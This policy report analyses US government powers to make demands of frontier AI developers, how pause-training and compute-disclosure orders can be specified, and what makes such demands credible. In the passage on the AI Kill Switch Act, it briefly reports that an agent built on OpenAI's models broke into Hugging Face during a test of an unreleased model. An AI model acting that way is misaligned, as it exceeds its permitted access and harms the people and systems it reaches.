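# Coordinating government demands on frontier AI developers across agencies and branches

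## Who in a government can make demands of AI developers, and with what powers?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In 2026, several parts of the US government made demands of these companies. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography (AFP, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

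Only the Commerce directive was a legal order. OpenAI was free to refuse the delay, and the NSA too was asking.

A demand, meaning any official call on a developer to do or stop something, can come from a department, an agency, a White House unit, a court, a congressional committee or a US state. These bodies hold quite different powers, and Congress wrote most of the federal ones to deal with other matters, such as steel mills, arms exports or untrustworthy suppliers. An official's influence over a developer depends on which of those powers fits the demand and on what the developer will do voluntarily.

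### What officials ask for

Demands apply to different stages of a model's development and use. A demand to pause training would stop the computation that produces a new model. Bills in Congress propose such a pause, which is the hardest demand to fit within existing US law.

A demand to stop a line of research is narrower, since the company may keep training models but must stop work on one subject. The NSA's request about cryptography is the clearest case. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

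Once a model exists, officials can ask the developer to hold it back, as with GPT-5.6, or to withdraw it. The June directive about foreigners led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

The two remaining demands are for information. Officials may want access to a model to test it before its public release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials may also want to know a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is a rough indicator of how capable the model will be. President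 Biden's 2023 order came close to this demand by requiring companies to report on their training activities, safety test results and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, defense officials wanted the company to drop restrictions on how the military could use its models.

### Orders, conditions and requests

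An order creates a legal duty. A developer that refuses faces penalties, but it can ask a court to strike the order down. The June directive was less clear-cut. Perez notes that Commerce never published it and that its legal basis remains unstated.

The government can set conditions in its contracts for AI services, and a developer that rejects them loses the business. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 strengthened this power. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted against administration policy. The money at stake is modest, though. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts Anthropic's Defense contract at up to $200 million and its annualised revenue at more than $47 billion by May, so the contract equals less than half of one percent of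 that revenue.

A request creates no legal duty, but developers often comply, partly because they fear the consequences of refusing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (May 2026) describes the labs as cooperating with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps". Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, add that labs fear bad headlines, since none wants to be the one that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. They were arguing for a voluntary testing period, so this is more a plausible prediction about motives than evidence of them.

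The law's vagueness helps the official who makes a demand. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that a defense secretary who threatens to use a doubtful power does not have to win in court, because the threat only has to be credible enough to change behaviour. This kind of informal pressure is called jawboning. The request about GPT-5.6 came about two weeks after Commerce had, in effect, taken Anthropic's best models off the market, so OpenAI had a recent example of the alternative to informal pressure.

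Developers may not comply with a government request. After the NSA's request became public, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement arguing that slowing research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP read the statement as a sign that the companies were continuing their encryption tests.

### CAISI, the government's testing centre

Much of the voluntary contact goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the White House adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

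CAISI tests models, often before release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The Commerce Secretary also made CAISI the government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI systems.

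The centre has no power to compel anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that it has no permanent standing in law and that developers take part by choice. It is also weak as an institution. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

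### The offices and their levers

CAISI is one of roughly ten places from which a demand can reach a US developer.

| Office | Main lever | Limits | What the lever reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, with its cyber and science offices | Instructions to federal agencies; voluntary pledges | An executive order directs officials, not companies | Government use; release, by persuasion |
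| Commerce: export controls | Directives that restrict foreign access | Aimed at foreigners, not at development as such | Sale and access |
| Commerce: CAISI | Testing agreements | Voluntary, with no statute behind them | Knowledge of unreleased models |
| Defense | Contract terms; exclusion of a supplier as a security risk | Courts can strike down an exclusion | Government use, and perhaps contractors' use |
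| NSA | Classified tests; requests | No licensing power | Release and research, by consent |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demands for documents and testimony; orders to delete models | Needs a breach of the laws it enforces | Business practices; finished models |
| Justice | Prosecutions and lawsuits | Needs a crime or another legal claim | Misuse, after the fact |
| Congress | Statutes, budgets, subpoenas | Has passed no law on halting AI | Anything, training included |
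| Courts | Injunctions; review of other offices' acts | Act only on cases that someone brings | Whatever the case concerns |
| States | Duties to report, assess and disclose | No power to halt a system | Information |

The White House has less power over AI developers than it appears to have. An executive order announces policy and directs executive officials, but it is not a statute, as a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI explains. Executive Order 14409 assigns tasks to the NSA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, Treasury and several other offices, but it expressly does not create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories promised internal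 controls, audits and outside evaluations. Days later, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

Government practice may be stricter than the documents suggest. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article gives no legal basis for these actions. Under current law, the most likely basis is the developers' consent.

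Export controls have had the most immediate effect on what a developer could offer. They concern foreign access, but a company that cannot tell which users are foreign has to block all users. The June directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a control like that could slow work inside a company even though it does not forbid a training run.

Two statutes let the government exclude a supplier. The Defense Department used both against Anthropic, though neither gave officials any authority over what the company trains. In August 2026 a federal district court in California struck down the designation made under one statute, along with an instruction that other defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other, so the department may keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

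Although known as a consumer agency, the FTC can order a company to delete its AI models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage firm, to delete face data and the face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. This remedy destroys a model after it is built and punishes the way the company obtained its data, so it would be a poor fit for a model that officials merely think too dangerous. Perez adds that outsiders can hardly check whether a model has been deleted, since weights are easy to copy. The Everalbum order relied on the firm's own sworn statement to confirm the deletion.

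The Justice Department has so far had a smaller role. Executive Order 14409 directs it to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, a directive aimed more at criminals than at developers. A separate December 2025 order directs federal officials to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court and to withhold federal funds, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that considers the order unlawful.

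### Can any of them stop a training run?

As of early December 2026, no US statute expressly gives any office the power to halt a training run. Perez found in October that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not grant powers to interrupt a system. The relevant bills were still in committee in late November.

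The remaining options are older statutes that an administration might stretch. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) ranked them by likely usefulness. Among the most promising were the Defense Production Act, the export rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions during an emergency that originates abroad. They also thought that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Two years later, Ball and Frazier doubt that courts would let a president use the emergency powers law to make US companies submit models for review, and they do not think the Defense Production Act fits either.

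Officials have used or threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 on AI. Title I lets the president put government orders at the front of a company's queue, make companies accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Title III authorizes loans and grants. Title VII includes a power to gather information from industry, which was the legal basis for Biden's 2023 reporting rule.

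Title VII is therefore the best existing legal basis for demanding that developers disclose their compute, though even that use is contestable. Ball and Frazier see the provision as an aid to finding weak points in supply chains, and they argue that compelled disclosure of a model itself does not fit neatly into the Act. Reporting how many operations a training run used looks closer to an ordinary industrial survey than handing over the model does.

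Authority to order a pause in training is much harder to find in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which exists to make companies produce things. The closest basis is the allocation clause, which a president might try to use to redirect data-centre capacity from a training run to a defense purpose. Rozenshtein reports that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording, would count against such a novel reading. A developer would probably obey at first, since refusal is a crime, and seek an emergency court order within days.

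In September 2026 Trump said that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, were enough to rein in AI threats. The Act was set at the time to expire in December, according to Phillips (2026), *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security, after a serious incident, order a company to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill does not mention training in its list of actions. It covers companies that offer their systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced the bill two days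 after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The testing exclusion matters because that breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal AI safety law. In Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, a company spokesperson says the draft would give the government power to "block or deter dangerous deployments". That power would not cover training.

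Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and its safety rules in place.

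## What must a demand to pause training or disclose compute specify?

The Casar bill is fairly precise about what it would ban, above what size, and until when. Most calls for a pause are much less specific. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. He gave neither a first limit nor a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, so a company that wanted to follow his proposal would not know where to begin.

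A demand must be precise as well as credible, because a developer may be sure that officials will punish disobedience and still not know which machines to switch off. Inspectors need precise wording too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that without a clear rule, nobody can say what counts as a violation.

### The parts of a pause order

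An order to "pause training" could cover pretraining alone, all training, or even developers' internal use of models for research. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Later training refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. Running a finished model is called inference. Developers do this for customers and also for themselves, since their models now write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind the next model.

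The phrase "pause training" can easily be ambiguous, as accounts of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 show. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause "its own model training". *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports more specifically that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, but only slowed its other development. Both accounts may be accurate, but an official who had read only the first could have thought that all development had stopped.

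ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on development inputs, such as compute, from rules that make labs hold finished models back for longer. Delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the lab keeps building in the meantime.

The demand must also specify a threshold, which regulators usually set in training compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that a company can estimate a model's compute before training it, but people often learn what the model can do only afterward. Compute thresholds become outdated quickly, however. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would within a year allow models with abilities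 that previously required three times as much compute. An order meant to last therefore needs a procedure for lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers capability thresholds and would block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that an agency such as CAISSI would set the thresholds and that Amodei proposed no values. Capability is closer to what officials worry about, but it is much harder to specify in an order that a company must obey within days.

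An order to pause training needs a start date and should specify whether developers must stop runs already under way. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so they can stop a run and resume it later with little lost work. A start date several weeks away would give companies a reason to rush their training before the pause begins. The pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. A set date is simple, but the danger may outlast it. If the order uses a condition such as "until security is adequate", it should name who decides whether the condition has been met.

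A demand to pause training must also specify its exceptions. Barnett would allow training runs with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains, and many proposals exempt safety research. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so whoever grants exceptions partly decides how much the pause achieves.

Finally, the order has to say what counts as proof of compliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised this problem with companies' voluntary slowdowns in the summer of 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Under Barnett's demanding version, governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check the hardware for prohibited training. The focus on training is practical, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of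 a few chips can run it afterwards.

### Two readings of "pause training"

Suppose the Commerce Department and the NSA both ask a developer to "pause training". Commerce has the next big model in mind and means pretraining. The NSA is worried about new abilities from any source and means everything that makes models more capable.

| Activity | Under Commerce's reading | Under the NSA's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
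| Pretraining a new model | Stops | Stops |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Continues | Stops |
| Experiments with better training methods | Continues | Stops |
| Using the newest model for AI research | Continues | Stops |
| Safety research | Continues | Depends on the exceptions |
| Serving customers | Continues | Continues |

Customers might notice no difference at first, because companies could stop building stronger models while people went on using ChatGPT or Claude as they do today (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Inside the company, the two readings would have very different effects. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative developer that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The NSA's reading would require the developer to idle that whole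 64% or move it to other work, while Commerce's would let it shift the chips reserved for pretraining to experiments.

Those experiments matter because they produce better training methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that pausing only the training runs would create a "software overhang," in which improved methods accumulate unused and progress may jump when the runs resume. Others could also steal the methods in the meantime.

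A developer that followed the narrow reading could honestly tell both offices that it had paused training, but the NSA would conclude that the company was defying it. A cautious company would ask both offices for written definitions, and until it received them, it would probably choose the reading that cost it less to follow.

Several researchers have tried to write definitions that leave less room for this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four:

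- Developers spend all their compute on serving customers. This is the simplest version, and the authors see it as a stopgap.
- Developers spend at least, say, 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, and they publish the code and results of the safety work so that outsiders can see what it was.
- Developers may use a model for AI research only if its training ended some time ago, perhaps nine months.
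- Developers must keep the risk they create below a ceiling, as judged by outside assessors. An example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The first is by far the easiest to check, since an auditor only has to look for any workload that is not serving customers. The last is closest to the real aim, but two competent assessors could disagree about a 1% risk by a factor of ten, and its authors say it would be less robust to government malice or incompetence. Larsen and Dean propose a middle option, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, instead recommends that the government first specify when automated AI research becomes severely risky, and only past that point push companies to move resources out of the riskiest work.

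### Counting the operations in a training run

Most thresholds are in FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOPS (FLOP per second), a measure of hardware speed. Total training compute is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the run achieves (utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds.

Take 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training. They run for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

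50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which this run would pass on day 6. President Biden's 2023 order and California's law set theirs at 10²⁶, which the run would pass on day 58. By the end, the run would have used about sixteen times the European threshold and a little more than one and a half times the American one.

That narrow margin makes the American threshold sensitive to definitions. If the developer splits the run into two of 45 days, each comes to about 7.8 × 10²⁵. Under a rule that applies to each run separately, neither reaches 10²⁶, even if the second run starts from the model the first one produced. If pretraining takes 54 of the 90 days and reinforcement learning the rest, a rule that covers only pretraining gives 9.3 × 10²⁵, also just under the threshold. At 25% utilisation, the full run totals only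 9.7 × 10²⁵. None of these changes would get the developer under 10²⁵, which would take sixteen separate runs if splitting were the only method used.

A good rule therefore counts all the compute used to develop a model, whichever run used it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

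### Where the reporting rules stand

Biden's 2023 order under the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 14110, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Besides the reports on training and safety tests, Belfield lists duties to describe security measures and to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. The order also covered clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The cluster in the example reaches half that speed, so the company would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

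In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The proposal applied to any training *run* above 10²⁶ operations, whereas the order had referred to *models* trained with that much, so on its face companies could avoid the proposed rule more easily by splitting training into several runs. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded the order, which left no general federal duty to report training compute.

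| Rule | Threshold | What a company must do | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ per model | Report training, security and test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | 10²⁶ per run | Report every quarter, including plans | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ in total | Notify the European Commission | Applies since August 2025 |
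| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, later training included | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European rule is the only one of the five that now makes a company notify a government because of its training compute. A developer has two weeks to do so after the model passes 10²⁵, or after the developer knows that it will. For a planned run like the one above, the two weeks could start before training begins. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can revise the threshold without new legislation, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note.

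California and New York use compute mainly to decide which companies their AI laws cover. Neither state asks for ongoing reports of how a developer uses its chips.

### What a compute disclosure has to fix

"Disclose your compute" is at least as vague as "pause training". The company in the example could answer that it owns 50,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It could instead report the 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations of its last big training run, or say that the run used 108 million chip-hours and list what its chips did for the rest of the year. An office that enforces export controls might want the number of chips, and an office that tests models might want the total operations for the run. An office checking on a pause would need to know how much of the company's computing goes into more capable models, which neither figure would show.

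The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland, Larsen and Dean all belong, has made the most detailed proposal for that purpose, which it calls "verified compute allocation disclosures". Under the fuller of its two published versions (Dean and Larsen 2026), the developer would log every workload, with the chip type, the chip-hours and the person or account responsible. It would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the workloads by whether they make models more capable, and estimate how many chips stood idle. Every two weeks it would publish the resulting shares of compute, an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

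The reporting period affects how early a government learns of a training run. Under a quarterly rule that covered only past activity, a developer could begin a ninety-day run just after one report and have a finished model by the next. Reports every two weeks would disclose the run soon after it began.

The demand should also name who receives the figures and who else may see them. Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish information that a company has asked them to keep confidential unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense. Dean and Larsen want the figures published so that competitors and the public can see that a company is slowing down. A government could publish the shares and give the detailed logs only to the auditor. The logs would still raise privacy problems, since some customers pay for services on the condition that the developer keeps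 no record of their conversations.

An official can check the reported figures against each other and against other records. Suppose the developer in the example reported only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its 90-day run. With 50,000 chips, that implies a utilisation of 13%, which is suspiciously low. Either the run was very poorly engineered or the chips were also used for other work. Purchase and delivery records would confirm the number of chips. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws around 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster needs about 70 megawatts when busy, and the electricity bills should reflect that. For rented chips, the cloud company's invoices should add up to 108 million chip-hours.

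None of these records shows what a chip was computing, and both training and serving customers use power. Belfield describes a more direct test, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

Hidden chips make compliance harder to check. Lifland argues that auditors have to check the uses a company shows them and also make sure it has no computing elsewhere, for instance through another firm. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, though they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. They also worry that a company could classify capabilities work as something else, which electricity bills would not reveal.

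A legal filing does not guarantee candour either. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Dean and Larsen would therefore put the compute figures in documents where a false statement has serious consequences, such as a company's financial disclosures.

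### Anthropic's six-week delay

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that pretraining was originally due to start in November, so the delay is at least six weeks. It adds that Anthropic wants the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions, and will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. No government ordered the delay, but it is a good test of what a narrow pause does.

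The delay covers only the pretraining of one model. Research on better methods and sales of existing models continue. Separately, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at more capable successors, with an exemption for safety work.

Amodei called a six-week pause "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair as a description of the commercial sacrifice, but the effect on dangerous capabilities looks tiny. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pause delays them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it adds that the group's model probably understates the delay a little. The delay is so short because research continues throughout the six weeks, so pretraining then starts with better methods.

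The same forecasts give a 14-day wait a much larger effect than a six-week delay, even though the wait is shorter. If Anthropic's rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Larsen and Dean think that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

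These numbers deserve some caution because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's, and the group openly favours a far longer slowdown. The estimates also concern different milestones. The ordering is more believable than the exact figures because the other measures slow research and the pretraining delay does not.

The delay is also nearly impossible to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post does mention that Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of October 26. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the filing is a reason to believe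 that Anthropic changed its schedule. A government that had ordered the same pause would still need the original schedule, access to the logs and the right to decide when the pause was over.

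## What makes a government's demand credible?

A developer can still refuse a pause order that has an exact threshold, a start date and an audit procedure. Its choice depends largely on credibility, which is how likely it thinks officials are to do what they have said or implied they will do. Promises need to be credible too, although people usually talk about the credibility of threats. A company that doubts the promise may refuse even when it fully believes the threat.

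Most of the theory of credible demands dates from the Cold War, when economists and political scientists studied why some threats of war worked and others failed. Much of it also applies to government demands on companies, with some exceptions.

### Making someone stop

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence keeps someone from starting something, while compellence, a term he coined, makes someone act or stop acting. A government can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, ideally for ever. To compel, it has to make the first move, and often it has to start the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives way. It must therefore pick a punishment that it can bear for that long.

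A pause order can deter or compel, depending on when it arrives. If the Commerce Department forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations before any company has begun one, it is trying to deter them. If it orders a company to halt a run in its second month, it is trying to stop something already under way, which Schelling thought had much of the difficulty of compellence. Officials then have to set a deadline and be ready to act against the company if it hasn't complied by then.

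Compellence needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no reason to begin. The right length depends on the demand. A week is enough for a company to stop a training run, but far too little for auditors to verify an account of all its chips.

A pause also has to last. Schelling argued that when complying means staying stopped, the party making the threat needs a pledge or guarantee, or a punishment it can resume. Officials can resume a daily fine if the company starts training again. Cancelling a contract works less well, since they would then have little left to cancel.

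Slow pressure can work when the target depends on the party making the threat. In June 1945 French forces were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, contrary to Allied plans, and warned that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French could not do without the supplies, and Truman got the withdrawal he wanted without doing anything they could call an attack. Withdrawing government business puts less pressure on an AI developer as large as Anthropic, which hardly needs the business.

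### The promise inside a threat

A threat influences someone only if obeying changes what happens to them. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling argued that pain can coerce people only if they can avoid it. Every coercive threat therefore needs an assurance, a stated or implied promise that whoever complies will escape the punishment.

Under deterrence, each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots is more evidence that staying back is safe. Compellence provides no such evidence in advance, because the target has to give something up before it finds out whether the threatener wants more. Ordinary blackmailers have the same problem, Schelling noted, and tax offices and libraries deal with it by offering forgiveness to people who come forward. An office that wants compute figures might need to do the same, since a developer's logs may contain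 evidence of an old violation.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a game in which a threat fails completely unless it comes with a promise. Here a government replaces Schelling's player Row and a developer replaces Column, with the payoffs unchanged. The developer moves first.

| | Government leaves it alone | Government punishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer carries on | Government 2, developer 5 | Government 1, developer 1 |
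| Developer pauses | Government 4, developer 4 | Government 5, developer 0 |

Without any commitments, the developer carries on. It knows that the government would then get a payoff of 2 from leaving it alone and only 1 from punishing it, so it expects to be left alone, with a payoff of 5.

Now suppose the government binds itself to punish a developer that carries on. Carrying on then gives the developer 1. If the developer pauses, the government still does better by punishing it (5) than by leaving it alone (4), so pausing gives the developer 0. The developer therefore carries on, even though it fully believes the threat. It pauses only if the government also binds itself to leave a paused developer alone, which raises the developer's payoff from pausing to 4.

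A government might have several reasons to want to punish a company that has just obeyed. It may want a further concession, a penalty may please voters, or officials may suspect the company is still hiding something.

### The developer's choice as a formula

The same reasoning works with probabilities. Let p_r be the chance of punishment after refusing and p_c the chance of punishment after complying. F is the size of the penalty, and C is what complying costs the developer. Refusing has an expected cost of p_r × F. Complying costs C for certain, plus p_c × F. The developer therefore complies when

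(p_r − p_c) × F > C

If F = 100, C = 30, p_r = 0.6 and p_c = 0.1, the left side is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which exceeds 30, so the developer complies. If p_c rises to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the left side falls to 20 and the developer refuses, although it believes the threat as much as before. With these values of F, C and p_r, the developer refuses once p_c passes 0.3.

Officials who think only about threats would probably misread that refusal as a sign that the company doubted their resolve, and they would threaten harder.

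| Case | p_r | p_c | (p_r − p_c) × F | C | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believable threat and assurance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | 30 | Complies |
| Same threat, weaker assurance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | 30 | Refuses |
| Harder threat, still weaker assurance | 0.8 | 0.55 | 25 | 30 | Refuses |
| Weaker assurance, cheaper demand | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | 15 | Complies |

If p_c stays at 0.4, a larger penalty would restore compliance only if F rose above 150. The third row of the table shows how a tougher line can fail if whatever makes officials look more determined also makes them look more likely to punish a developer whether or not it complies. The fourth row shows the effect of asking for less.

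The biggest part of what a frontier developer loses by complying (C) is usually its lead over competitors. C is therefore smaller when the same order binds those competitors, and smaller still if the developer already wanted to slow down. A vague demand raises the chance that a company is punished despite complying (p_c), because a company that follows one office's reading of the demand may look defiant to another.

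The formula assumes that the penalty is the same size after refusal and after compliance, and that the company weighs risks in proportion to their probability. But a real board might give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of ruin. Nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI company, so the formula is more useful for finding what is wrong with a demand than for predicting how the company will respond.

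The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of up to $20 million a day may be too small to enforce the most drastic order it is meant to back, a shutdown of a company's whole service. Anthropic's revenue in May was running at nearly $130 million a day. If the fine were the only penalty, the company might find it cheaper to disobey such an order, even with p_r at 1 and p_c at 0. Revenue overstates what the company would lose by complying, since it would save on computing while serving nobody, and defying the government would also have consequences beyond the fine.

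### Costly signals

Officials can claim to be resolved even when they are not, so to convince a sceptical developer they need a costly signal, an act or statement with drawbacks that an unresolved government would not accept.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to send a credible signal. Leaders *tie their hands* when they arrange to suffer later if they back down. They *sink costs* when they take a costly step, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the cost whatever happens. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also carries a greater risk of war because they may then have to fight.

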